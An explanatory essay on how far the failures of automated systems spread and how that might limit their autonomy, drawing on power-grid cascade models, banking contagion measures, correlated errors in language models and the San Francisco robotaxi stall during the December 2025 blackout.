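# Blast radius: how far the failures of autonomous systems spread, and how that should limit what they decide alone

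## What blast radius means and why it bears on autonomy

The blast radius, or reach, of an automated system is the number of people, machines, accounts or places that one failure can affect before someone or something stops it. The idea applies to any system that acts without waiting for a human, whether or not it uses machine learning. Examples include self-driving cars, trading programs, the switches that protect power lines, and software agents that carry out tasks on a company's computers. Some engineers and regulators now argue that a system's reach should limit how much it decides alone.

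A driverless car might misjudge a gap at a junction and hit a cyclist. That may kill someone, but it can hurt only the people at that junction. If the company that runs the fleet instead sends every car the same faulty instruction, and each car stops where it is, the failure might injure nobody and still block streets across a whole city, with ambulances stuck behind the stalled cars.

Severity means how badly a failure harms each person or thing it affects. The crash at the junction has a small reach but the greatest possible severity, while the mass stop has a wide reach but low severity. Reversibility means whether anyone can undo the effects, at what cost and how fast. Staff can probably get stalled cars moving within hours, whereas the cyclist's death is permanent. These properties need not offset each other. A faulty instruction that made every car misjudge junctions would be far-reaching,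 severe and irreversible at once.

Probability is easy to confuse with reach because both go into an estimate of expected harm. Suppose a company runs 1,000 cars, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of stalling on any given day. If the cars stall independently, the company should expect about one stalled car a day and will practically never see fifty. Suppose instead that the cars never stall by themselves but all depend on one server, which has a one in 1,000 chance of failing on any given day. The average is still one stalled car a day, but typically no cars stall for two or three years, and then all 1,000 stall at once. The average failure rate doesn't show that a towing service able to handle the first fleet would be overwhelmed by the second.

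### From explosives to AI agents

In explosives, blast radius means the distance from a detonation within which the blast does damage. Cloud and security engineers use the term for everything that fails or is exposed because of a crashed server, a bad configuration change or a stolen password. The blog post *Blast Radius Thinking* (2026) gives the usual security version, which is that a stolen credential does damage in proportion to what it can open. An account that can only read one storage folder has a tiny blast radius, while an administrator's account has an enormous one. This is the reason for the old rule of least privilege, which is to give each program only the access its job requires.

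Writers on AI agents (programs built around a language model that can call tools and change other systems) have adopted the term but define it differently. NHI Management Group, an industry group, defines an agent's blast radius as the data, systems and business actions that the agent can affect if someone misuses or manipulates it. It also counts the sensitivity of the data, so its measure includes severity as well as reach. Obsidian Security's *AI Agent Blast Radius* (2026) stays closer to reach alone, but measures it by the authority an agent has while running, which may exceed what its configuration suggests. If an agent runs on its creator's administrator credentials, for instance, anyone who invokes the agent inherits that access. Bobriakov (2026), in *Blast Radius Engineering*, adds time to the measure by considering how much damage the agent can do before the system detects and stops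 it.

A system's permissions limit how much damage a failure can do, while its speed and the time to stop it determine how much of that damage occurs. Time to stop is the interval between the first wrong action and the moment someone halts or isolates the system. Suppose two agents have identical permissions over a million customer records, and one wrongly deletes ten records a minute while the other deletes 10,000. If staff take five minutes to notice and stop each agent, the first deletes 50 records and the second 50,000.

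Autonomy tends to lengthen that interval. Entrust's *Why Agentic AI Expands Blast Radius and How Identity Limits It* (2026) notes that a person who makes a mistake usually stops, gets confused or asks a colleague, while an agent carries on with its plan until something outside interrupts it, such as a rate limit or a person who happens to notice. Entrust sells identity software and has an interest in the problem looking large, but the mechanism is plausible, and it applies to a trading program written in the 1990s as much as to a language model. However, a developer can build an agent that stops and asks.

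### How one failure becomes many

In a common-cause failure, many units fail together because they share software, data, a supplier or a control centre. One unit's failure does not cause another's. The number of units that depend on the faulty element determines the size of the failure from the start, and all of them can fail within the same second.

In a cascade, each part that fails puts load or stress on others, and some of those fail in turn. When a power line trips, its current shifts to neighbouring lines, which may overheat and trip as well. The final size of a cascade depends on how much spare capacity the neighbouring parts had and on how many further failures each failure causes on average, so nobody can predict it from the first failure alone.

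Remedies for cascades don't work well against common-cause failures, and vice versa. Spare capacity can halt a cascade, but a backup server running the same faulty software will fail along with the main one. Updating a few cars before the rest helps against a common cause but does nothing for an overloaded power line. Real failures also mix the two. If one instruction stops 1,000 cars, those stops have a common cause, but the traffic jams behind them are a cascade, because they trap other vehicles and then block more streets. Robotaxi fleets stopped together in San Francisco in 2025 and in Wuhan in 2026.

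The best-known account of why small failures grow in some systems comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He judged systems on two dimensions, interactive complexity and tight coupling. A system is interactively complex when its parts can affect each other in unplanned ways that operators cannot see or cannot immediately understand. It is tightly coupled when a change in one part quickly changes others. Ohio University's *Book Review*, a teaching summary of the book, gives four marks of tight coupling: the process cannot wait, its steps have a fixed order, there is only one way to reach the goal, and there is little slack.

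A system can be complex or tightly coupled without being both. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so if it breaks, the damage spreads straight downstream and everyone understands why. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so if a lecturer falls ill, someone else teaches the class or the class waits. Nuclear plants are both complex and tightly coupled. In *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on the theory, Perrow argues that serious accidents in such systems are "normal" in the sense that they are inevitable, though rare. This is because two or more small failures will sooner or later interact in a way that defeats the safeguards, and tight coupling then lets the damage cascade before anyone understands it.

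Perrow's main case was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A leak of perhaps a cup of water probably triggered a false signal, and two cooling pumps stopped. Emergency pumps started, but their water was blocked by valves that maintenance staff had left closed two days earlier. A relief valve then stuck open. The operators believed it was shut because a light on the control panel showed only that it had been signaled to close. According to Ohio University, all of this took thirteen seconds. The operators followed their training, which made matters worse, and over half of the core melted. Perrow credits someone who arrived about two hours in with the insight that saved the rest of the core.

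The damage still stayed mostly inside the building. Thirty-three hours into the accident, hydrogen exploded with about half the pressure that the containment building could withstand. The operators' decisions had failed to keep the accident small, but the building's thick concrete shell limited how far the damage spread. More generally, containment is any technical or legal limit that stops a failure from spreading past a set boundary.

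Perrow already distinguished incidents from accidents by how far the damage spread. An incident damaged only a single part or unit, such as one valve or one steam generator, while an accident disrupted a subsystem or the whole plant. He also sorted victims by how far removed they were from operating the system: operators first, then users such as passengers, then bystanders, then future generations. As damage spreads further, it harms more bystanders and future generations, who never agreed to the risk and often gain nothing from it.

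Perrow's discussion of Bhopal suggests that a clean record should give little comfort. In 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in the Indian city killed thousands of people. The US government later counted 17 chemical releases in the United States over 20 years with the same catastrophic potential. None became a comparable disaster, because the other conditions for a catastrophe, such as the wrong wind or an unwarned population nearby, were missing. An operator can therefore run a system for decades and see only small accidents, even if the effects of a failure could spread enormously far.

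Perrow based his recommendations on each technology's catastrophic potential and the cost of doing without it. He recommended abandoning nuclear power and nuclear weapons, restricting some marine transport and DNA research, and tolerating and improving the rest. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, call this too pessimistic. They agree that backup devices add complexity and can themselves cause accidents. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added for safety broke loose and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But they object that redundancy is the only engineering remedy Perrow considers, when designers can also simplify a system or decouple its parts. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers split the sky into sectors, limited handovers between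 them, and kept aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a controller's mistake.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Perrow's own encyclopedia entry lists redesign for looser coupling as an alternative to abandonment, and it uses air traffic control as an example too. They differ mostly over how often redesign is feasible at a bearable cost, a question that probably has no general answer.

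### Autonomy as a setting

A developer who worries about how far a system's failures could spread can also change how much the system does alone, if autonomy is something a developer can set. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) treats autonomy as a capacity, an agent's ability to operate without outside guidance. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats it as a design decision, the extent to which the developer has built the agent to operate without its user's involvement. By the second definition, a very capable agent that must consult its user before every action has little autonomy, and a crude program that runs unattended has a lot. That definition is more useful for questions about permission, because nobody can grant or withhold a capacity. A company can, however, decide a system's permitted autonomy, meaning which actions the system may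 take without a person's prior approval and within what limits.

Engineers had scales for degrees of automation long before language models. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) was meant to help designers decide how far to automate each of four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. It drew on a ten-step scale that runs from a person doing everything to a computer that acts alone and ignores the person. At the fifth step, the computer acts only if a person agrees, which is human approval. At the sixth, it acts unless a person vetoes the action within a limited time, which is a form of human supervision, since someone watches and can stop the system.

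Parasuraman and colleagues judged a design mainly by its effects on the human operator, such as workload, complacency and loss of skill. They treated the consequences of a wrong decision as a secondary criterion.

The best-known scale of autonomy covers cars. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering standards body SAE, defines six levels, from no driving automation at Level 0 to full driving automation at Level 5. The levels differ in whether the person or the system performs the driving task, and under what conditions. A reseller's listing for SAE's September 2026 revision still describes the top level in these terms, as automated driving in all conditions in which humans can drive. The levels don't measure how far a failure would spread. One test car and a fleet of 3,000 can both be at Level 4, even if a single server can stop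 all 3,000. The standard wasn't designed to measure this, so a regulator can't use an SAE level as a stand-in for risk.

Feng and colleagues define their levels by what is left for the user to do. They describe five versions of the agent, each with the same model and tools and the same request for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
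|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work; the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares planning and tasks with the agent and can take over its work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and direction, and can pause the agent but not take over |
| 4 | Approver | Clears obstacles, supplies passwords and signs off consequential actions |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity logs and can use an emergency off-switch |

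They also separate autonomy from agency, which depends partly on the tools an agent has. Their example is an agent that runs in the background all day without supervision but can call only a calculator. It has high autonomy but could probably do little damage beyond producing wrong sums. Another agent may have many tools but ask for feedback at every turn. How far failures spread depends more on an agent's tools and environment than on its level of autonomy, so a developer can adjust both the agent's autonomy and what it can reach.

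Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body test an agent and certify the highest level of autonomy at which it may operate, given its capabilities and environment. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate. But they warn that requiring user approval may achieve little. Users who stop paying attention approve actions by reflex, and an agent may not reliably recognise which of its actions are consequential enough to ask about. If a Level 4 agent needs only one click to do what a Level 5 agent does without asking, the risks are much the same. They think the risks of Level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but that careful development may be justified in a closed environment, where the agent's actions cannot affect the outside world.

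Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, distinguish the two settings more sharply. Their "Approval Gate" blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person, sorting them by reversibility and potential damage. Their "Blast Radius Control" is a separate set of nested limits on files, network access, request rates and spending. They want both because an agent can do harm through a series of actions that each look safe to the person approving them. They observe that Codex CLI, a coding agent, can offer a fully automatic mode because it runs in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment that limits the damage, though this argument depends on how well the sandbox works.

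### The question

Intuitively, a system should have less autonomy the further its failures could reach. If one wrong action can affect a million people, a person should have to agree to it first. Several published schemes already tie autonomy to consequences in roughly this way. Alternatively, reach could determine how tightly a system is contained and how much proof of safety its developer must supply before release. A system with a large possible reach would then need strong limits and strong evidence, but might act alone once it had them.

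Perrow found that dangerous systems have contradictory requirements, which makes the choice harder. Tightly coupled systems need immediate, prearranged responses, and a person asked for approval will often be too slow. Interactively complex systems need someone who can make sense of a situation that no designer foresaw, as the newcomer at Three Mile Island did. A switch that protects a power line has to open within a fraction of a second, too quickly for anyone to approve, but if it opens wrongly it can help to black out a region.

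## How the spread of a failure is measured

Limiting a system's autonomy according to how far its failures could spread requires an estimate of that spread. Engineers use one method for units that fail together from a shared cause and another for failures that spread from part to part. They have plenty of data on ordinary failures but very little on the worst ones, which such a limit is mainly meant to address.

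### Shared causes

In both of the fleets of 1,000 cars described earlier, each car has a one in 1,000 chance of stalling on a given day. If the cars stall independently, no car stalls on about 37% of days, and exactly one stalls on another 37%. Ten or more stall on the same day about once in 25,000 years. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the daily number of stalled cars varies around its average of one, is one car in this fleet and 32 in the fleet that depends on a single server.

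Real fleets probably lie somewhere between these extremes. Reliability engineers describe the mixture with the beta factor, β, the share of each unit's failure rate that comes from a cause common to the whole group. Suppose β is 0.1 for the cars. Each car then has a 0.0009 chance per day of stalling by itself, and there is a 0.0001 chance per day that all of them stall together. On an ordinary day, an average of about 0.9 cars stall, and a mass stop happens about once in 27 years. The long-run average is still one car a day, but ten years of records would most likely show no evidence of the shared cause.

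Even a small β can greatly reduce the benefit of backup equipment. Suppose a plant has two pumps, either of which can cool it alone, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing when needed. If the pumps fail independently, both fail one time in a million. With a β of 0.1, both fail about one time in 10,000, a hundred times as often. A third pump of the same make barely helps, since the shared cause disables it too.

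The beta factor is a crude model because it assumes that every component in the group fails whenever the common cause occurs, according to PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a help page for reliability software. It can't represent, for example, a bad software update that would stop only the 300 cars that downloaded it. Engineers who need to model partial failures use the alpha-factor model, which assigns a separate probability to the failure of exactly one unit, exactly two, and so on. That takes more data, and an operator that has never had a partial mass failure has nothing to estimate those probabilities from.

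### Cascades as family trees

Neither model describes a failure that grows. To do that, the electrical engineer Ian Dobson and his colleagues used the branching process, a mathematical model that others had applied to family trees and epidemics. A cascade starts with an average of θ initial failures. Each failure produces a random number of "child" failures in the next stage, with an average of λ, the propagation rate. Those failures can produce more in turn, and the cascade ends at the first stage in which nothing fails.

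Ren and Dobson (2008), in *Using Transmission Line Outage Data to Estimate Cascading Failure Propagation*, use a Poisson distribution for the number of child failures that each parent failure produces in their model. This is reasonable when each failure puts a small extra strain on many other parts. They claim only that the model produces the right numbers, not that each parent literally causes its children.

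The θ initial failures produce θλ failures in the next stage, then θλ², and so on. As long as λ is below 1, the whole series adds up to θ/(1 − λ). This is what happens after a single initial failure:

| λ | Average total failures | Standard deviation of the total | Chance that nothing follows the first failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 0.6 | 82% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 61% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 30 | 41% |

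When λ is 0.9, about one cascade in 60 involves 100 failures or more. But even then, four initial failures in ten cause no others, so an operator who has seen only a few failures might think the system is fairly safe. Small changes in λ also matter much more when λ is high. Cutting it from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the average cascade, from ten failures to five, while cutting it from 0.2 to 0.1 hardly changes the average.

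As λ approaches 1, the formula goes to infinity. Real networks are finite, so the largest cascades grow until they run out of parts to affect or are contained. If λ is above 1, each stage tends to be bigger than the one before, and a single failure has a substantial chance of bringing down most of the system.

Utilities log the minute at which each power line trips, which is enough to estimate λ. Ren and Dobson count outages more than an hour apart as separate cascades, because operators have usually finished responding within an hour. Within a cascade, a gap of more than a minute marks a new stage, because automatic protection has usually finished acting by then. They estimate λ by dividing the number of child outages by the number of parents. On a system of about 200 lines, they counted 396 outages over nine years, of which 296 were initial outages and 100 were children, so λ was about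 0.25 (100/396).

*Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events* (Dobson and Carreras, 2010) applied the method to ten years of records from a North American utility, covering 8,864 outages in 5,227 cascades. The average λ was 0.29, but it rose as cascades went on. The 6,254 initial outages led to 1,143 in the next stage, or 0.18 each, and those led to 434 more, or 0.38 each. The rate then climbed to 0.52 and 0.68 and levelled off at around 0.75. At these rates, an initial outage accounts for about 1.4 outages in total, counting itself, while an outage four stages into a cascade accounts for four.

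Dobson and Carreras also calculated that reducing λ early in a cascade prevents long cascades better than reducing it later. Stages can follow each other within minutes, while operators may need most of an hour to respond, so the best time to intervene may pass before anyone acts. On a grid, at least, this is a reason to contain failures automatically rather than wait for human approval.

A barrier around the first failed power line would often be in the wrong place, though, because outages can jump to distant lines. Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2015), in *Obtaining Statistics of Cascading Line Outages Spreading in an Electric Transmission Network*, traced 14 years of outages across a utility's network. Of 6,687 cascades, 84% stopped after the first stage. When a cascade continued, the next outage was on a neighbouring line only about 17% of the time, and half of the steps covered more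 than 100 miles of line.

The estimate of λ also depends on what the analyst counts. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) tracks line outages together with lost power supply and isolated parts of the network. By this combined measure, the system was closer to the critical point than any one type of outage suggested. Likewise, an operator that counts crashed servers but not the customers' systems that fail because of them would tend to underestimate how far its failures spread.

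### Heavy tails

When λ is close to 1, the branching process produces many tiny cascades and a few enormous ones, and recorded blackouts show a similar pattern. *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series* (Carreras, Newman and colleagues, 2004) examined 15 years of North American blackouts and found that the larger ones roughly followed a power law. The chance of a blackout exceeding a large size x was therefore roughly proportional to x^−α, where the constant α determines how quickly larger blackouts become rare.

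If α is 1, a blackout ten times as large is ten times as rare. Blackouts that affect 100,000 to a million people then contribute as much to the expected loss as those that affect 10,000 to 100,000. If α is below 1, the larger blackouts contribute more. *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* reports an α of 1 for the power lost in North American blackouts. In *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems*, Hartmann, Deng and colleagues (2023) list earlier estimates from several countries that correspond to an α between 0.3 and 1. (The paper gives the exponent of the probability density, which is α + 1.) In *North American Blackout Time Series Statistics and Implications for Blackout Risk*, Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2016) conclude that large blackouts in the western grid carry more total risk than medium-sized ones, even though they are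 rarer.

Averages are unreliable under these conditions. In *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost*, Ahmad and Dobson (2025) estimated what outages cost the customers of five US utilities, using 6 to 17 years of records, and found values of α from 0.73 to 1.47. If a power law has an α of 1 or less and no upper limit, its mean is infinite. If α is between 1 and 2, the mean is finite but the standard deviation is infinite, so the sample average converges very slowly as the sample grows.

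Real losses have a ceiling, so Ahmad and Dobson also tried capping the power law at the loss from a month-long total blackout. For four of the five utilities, the standard error of the estimated mean was still larger than the mean, even though each had between 271 and 701 large events to average. In *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI*, Ahmad and Dobson (2026) calculate how many large events a utility must record to estimate the minutes of supply lost to them each year to within about 10%. With a capped power law, a utility would need between 18,000 and 370,000 events, which would take roughly 450 to 5,000 years at the rate these utilities have them.

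The usual index of reliability leaves out the worst days, which makes it steadier but useless for judging how far a failure spreads. Ahmad and Dobson instead average the logarithms of the event sizes, which takes only 200 large events for the same accuracy.

Expected loss is hard to estimate from records when most of it comes from rare disasters, which is a serious problem for any rule based on it. Suppose an automated system has 100 minor failures a year, costing $1,000 each, and a 1% chance each year of a disaster costing $100 million. Its expected loss is $1.1 million a year, and over 90% of that comes from the disaster. But there is about a 90% chance that no disaster occurs in ten years, and the average recorded loss would then be $100,000 a year. With one disaster, it would be about $10 million a year. A regulator who relied on these records and allowed autonomy to systems with an expected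 loss below $500,000 a year would probably approve this one, then ban it after a disaster, although the risk hadn't changed. A rule that required a person's approval whenever the expected loss exceeded the cost of asking would have the same weakness.

A regulator could instead limit the chance that a failure exceeds a chosen size. Ahmad and Dobson similarly recommend that utilities report how often large events occur and how steeply the tail falls. A regulator could also set a hard limit on size, as cloud companies try to do when they partition their customers. If the limit is low enough and holds, the average can be estimated again.

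Researchers still disagree about why blackout sizes follow a power law. Carreras and colleagues proposed in 2004 that grids move towards a critical point as growing demand uses up spare capacity and engineers respond by adding more. But *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* finds that the waiting times between blackouts don't fit that account. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) attributes the power law to the sizes of cities, which also follow a power law. It also finds a finite mean for the number of customers affected, so averages may be more reliable for that measure than for cost.

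In *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020), Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues discuss simulations in which cascades are either very small or large enough to engulf much of the network. They try to reconcile these results with the power law by varying how much overload the lines tolerate and how overloaded lines fail. If some systems do follow this pattern of very small or very large cascades, their regulators can't extrapolate from small failures to large ones.

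### CoVaR and DebtRank

Economists face a similar problem with banks, which can fail together or bring each other down. Two of their measures estimate how much one bank's trouble matters to the rest.

CoVaR builds on value at risk, the loss that a bank or a market will exceed only with some small probability, such as 5%. Adrian and Brunnermeier (2008), in *CoVaR*, calculate the value at risk of the whole financial system when one bank is in distress, and again when that bank is in its median state. The difference is ΔCoVaR. Suppose the system has a 5% chance of losing more than $10 billion when a bank is having a normal week, and a 5% chance of losing more than $40 billion when that bank is in distress. The bank's ΔCoVaR is then $30 billion.

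ΔCoVaR doesn't show whether the bank caused the system's losses. A recession that hurts every bank would raise it just as a chain of defaults would, but the two need different remedies. The measure also relies on past periods of distress, which may be few. Adrian and Brunnermeier calculate that a forward-looking version at the end of 2006 would have predicted over a third of the ΔCoVaR that materialised in the 2007–09 crisis, which is useful as a warning but leaves most of it unpredicted.

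DebtRank, which Stefano Battiston and colleagues introduced in 2012, follows losses from bank to bank. *DebtRank-transparency* (2013) gives the formulas. The impact of bank i on bank j is the amount i owes j divided by j's capital, up to a maximum of 1. Each bank passes on distress in proportion to the share of its capital it has lost. The final score is the sum of the other banks' distress, weighted by each bank's share of total lending between banks.

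Suppose bank A owes 40 to bank B and 10 to bank C, B owes 20 to C, and C owes 30 to A, all in millions of dollars. B has capital of 80 and C has 50. If A defaults and repays nothing, B loses half its capital and C loses a fifth. B's losses then reduce the value of its debt to C. A full default by B would cost C 40% of its capital, so B's loss of half its capital costs C another 20%, bringing C's total loss to 40%. Weighting these losses by each bank's share of total lending, 0.4 for B and 0.3 for C, gives A a DebtRank of 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.32. A's default therefore puts about a third of the network's economic value in distress, not counting A itself. A count of bankruptcies would show no spread, because B and C both survive.

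The loans in this example form a loop, since C also owes money to A. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) explains that DebtRank lets distress travel along each link only once, because otherwise it could go round a loop indefinitely and the total would have no clear economic meaning.

DebtRank also has limitations. According to *Systemic-risk-efficient asset allocation* (2018), it assumes that lenders recover nothing from a defaulting bank in the short run, which will exaggerate some losses. *What is the Minimal Systemic Risk in Financial Exposure Networks?* (2019) notes that it covers only direct exposures, and that the data it needs on who owes what to whom is often restricted. Banks can also hurt each other without any loan between them. For instance, if two banks own the same shares, a forced sale by one lowers the value of the other's holding. *Quantification of systemic risk from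 overlapping portfolios in the financial system* (2018) extends DebtRank to such cases. The basic calculation still omits a shock that hits every bank at once, unless the analyst includes it at the start.

### Mistakes that AI models share

A company that runs several AI models can use one to catch another's mistakes only if the models make different mistakes. Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan argued in 2021 that employers can be worse off when they all screen applicants with the same algorithm. Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg later argued that applicants may benefit on average, since those who get several offers can choose among them.

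Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether different models make different mistakes in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. For each pair of models, they measured how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong. On Helm, the average was 60%, compared with the third expected if models chose among the wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face data, it was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% expected at random.

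Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. If that trend has continued, the more capable models released since may share even more of their errors.

Some of this agreement may have causes other than shared flaws. Many multiple-choice questions have one especially tempting wrong answer, which independent models and people would also tend to choose. Some official answers may also be wrong, in which case good models will agree with each other because they are right. Such questions would make up a larger share of the best models' apparent errors, which might partly explain why more accurate models agree more. Using the random baseline therefore probably overstates how much of the correlation comes from shared flaws.

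Errors that models share could have large practical effects. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade another, the grader tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct whenever it shared the error. A second model that checks an agent's actions may therefore work well most of the time but fail exactly when the agent does.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market, using models' ratings of real résumés. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of its applicants. If 20 firms ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. However, competent human recruiters would also agree that some applicants are unqualified, so shared mistakes don't explain the whole gap.

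Correlated errors resemble failures with a common cause, but agents that pass messages to each other can also have cascades, in which one agent's mistake becomes another's input. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes experiments that planted an error in the instructions of the first agent in a group and tracked the share of agents that adopted it. In workflows where agents work one after another, the error advanced step by step. Where an agent hears from several others, repetition makes the error more persuasive. If each colleague who repeats a false claim has an independent 30% chance of convincing an agent, the chance that at least one of three colleagues succeeds is 66%.

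Unlike power lines, agents can also correct errors, so *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) proposes an amplification factor for a chain of agents. The factor is above 1 if false content has grown along the chain and below 1 if the agents have reduced it. Like λ, it has a threshold at 1, but it tracks a score for how false the text is, while λ counts new failures.

*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents REPA, a method for predicting how vulnerable a group of agents is from the behaviour of its members. REPA separately estimates how earlier messages enter an agent's input and how the agent responds to errors in that input, then combines these estimates to predict the errors in the final answer. It was tested with three Qwen base models, six workflows and ten sets of knowledge and reasoning tasks. The average rank correlation between predicted and actual error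 propagation was 0.84, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering, compared with 0.47 for a direct statistical regression.

This suggests that developers may be able to find the weak points in a group of agents before a failure occurs. But all three base models belong to one family, and the tasks were limited to question answering. Agents in live systems can affect more than the text other agents read, for example by deleting a database, so estimating λ for those systems would require records of what agents did and what broke afterwards.

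### Missing data

All of these methods require someone to know which systems depend on which, and that knowledge is often incomplete. On the Helm leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two. A customer who bought both for safety might have bought nearly the same model twice. Operators of cars, trading programs and cloud services can also have hidden dependencies, such as a supplier that two of their own suppliers share, and may discover them only when the systems that rely on them fail together.

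Even with a complete map, the rates would be uncertain. Ren and Dobson found that one year of data on their network, about 25 cascades, estimated λ with a standard error of about 0.14. That error makes little difference when λ is around 0.25, but around 0.9 an engineer would be unable to tell whether the average cascade involves four failures or is limited only by the size of the network. Halving the error takes four times as many cascades.

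The conditions also change. In *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric*, Dobson (2018) estimates that cascades of ten or more stages make up 3.7% of those that begin during storms and 0.4% of those that begin at other times. He calculates that it takes about 1,000 cascades to estimate the overall share of such long cascades to within a factor of 1.5. The utility he studied has that many roughly every two years. (Dobson's own figure is 1.3 years, but he seems to have divided by the yearly number of outages instead of cascades.)

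Operators of newer automated systems have no comparable record. If a robotaxi fleet runs for 1,000 days without a mass stop, its operator can be 95% confident only that such stops happen less than about once every 333 days. If the fleet has had two mass stops, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number over the same period is about 0.2 to 7. The operator may also have replaced the driving software several times during that time, in which case part of the record describes software that is no longer in use.

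## Robotaxi fleets that stopped together: San Francisco 2025 and Wuhan 2026

Robotaxi crashes, which usually harm only the people nearby, are common enough for researchers to compare the cars with human drivers.

Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, published the best-known peer-reviewed comparison of robotaxis with human drivers in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. It covers the 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven with nobody behind the wheel up to January 2025, and compares their crash rates with benchmarks for human drivers in the same places, on the same types of road and in the same types of vehicle. Waymo's cars had significantly lower rates of crashes with any reported injury, crashes in which an airbag deployed, and crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse. The largest part of the difference came from collisions between vehicles at intersections,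 where the rate of injury crashes was 96% lower.

Waymo has an obvious interest in this result, and the distance is too short to show much about death rates. American traffic kills a little over one person per 100 million miles, so average human drivers would probably have caused no more than one or two deaths over the same distance. Waymo had passed 100 million miles by December 2025, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world*, but that is still a small sample for fatal crashes.

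The Chinese internet company Baidu runs the Apollo Go robotaxis. Its chief executive, Robin Li, said in November 2026 that their safety record was about ten times that of human drivers, according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026). That number is hard to interpret without knowing which crashes Baidu counted, over what distance and against which drivers.

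Crash rates also leave out mass stops. A stationary car that delays an ambulance by 40 minutes doesn't count as a crash, so a fleet with an excellent crash record could still block a city's streets.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid passenger services, that 829 of its cars had driven in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm.

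Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where each vehicle stops and then takes its turn. In some cases, a car also sends a request to Waymo's remote staff to confirm that it can cross, and waits for an answer. This caused few problems at dark signals in the first hours of the outage, but at about 5 pm requests rose well above their usual number, staff fell behind, and some cars stood waiting at intersections. Waymo doesn't explain the timing. The sun set shortly before 5 pm that day, so darkness may have made the cars less certain, but that is a guess.

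The request for human approval was therefore the bottleneck. On a normal day, a fairly small remote staff can support a large fleet because cars run into difficulty at different times, but the outage made many cars request approval at once.

Once requests exceed what staff can answer, waiting times grow quickly. Suppose staff can answer 1,000 requests an hour. If 900 arrive, each car waits briefly. If 1,500 arrive, 500 go unanswered in the first hour, and a car that asks at the end of that hour waits 30 minutes, even if its own request takes only seconds to answer.

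Overload can also make itself worse. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noted that pictures of the blackout showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Staff might then need to free one particular car before they could free the rest, which is difficult if their system treats every car as independent. Smith suspected that poor methods for sorting and assigning requests had added to the delays caused by the shortage of staff. He was speculating, and wrote most of his comments before Waymo confirmed the backlog.

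The timeline below draws on Waymo's filing and the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which give the city's account of the effects on its emergency services and public transport.

| Time | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic signals go dark | Waymo |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that blocks the way for other crews | SFMTA |
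| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal | Waymo |
| 5:14 pm | The city dispatches an ambulance, which a stalled Waymo car then blocks | SFMTA |
| 5:32 pm | The city dispatches crews to another fire, and a Waymo car blocks one of them | SFMTA |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service and speeds up its efforts to park or recall cars | Waymo |
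| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives the largest number of reports about robotaxis | SFMTA |

The car at the substation was in the way more than two hours before the surge in requests, so the backlog doesn't explain every blockage.

Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area, an average of about two for each of the 829 cars. In its description of a March 2026 city hearing, SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, mistook the stops for cars and wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. After more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Staff or emergency workers retrieved the rest, about 60 cars, some of which had already parked out of the way.

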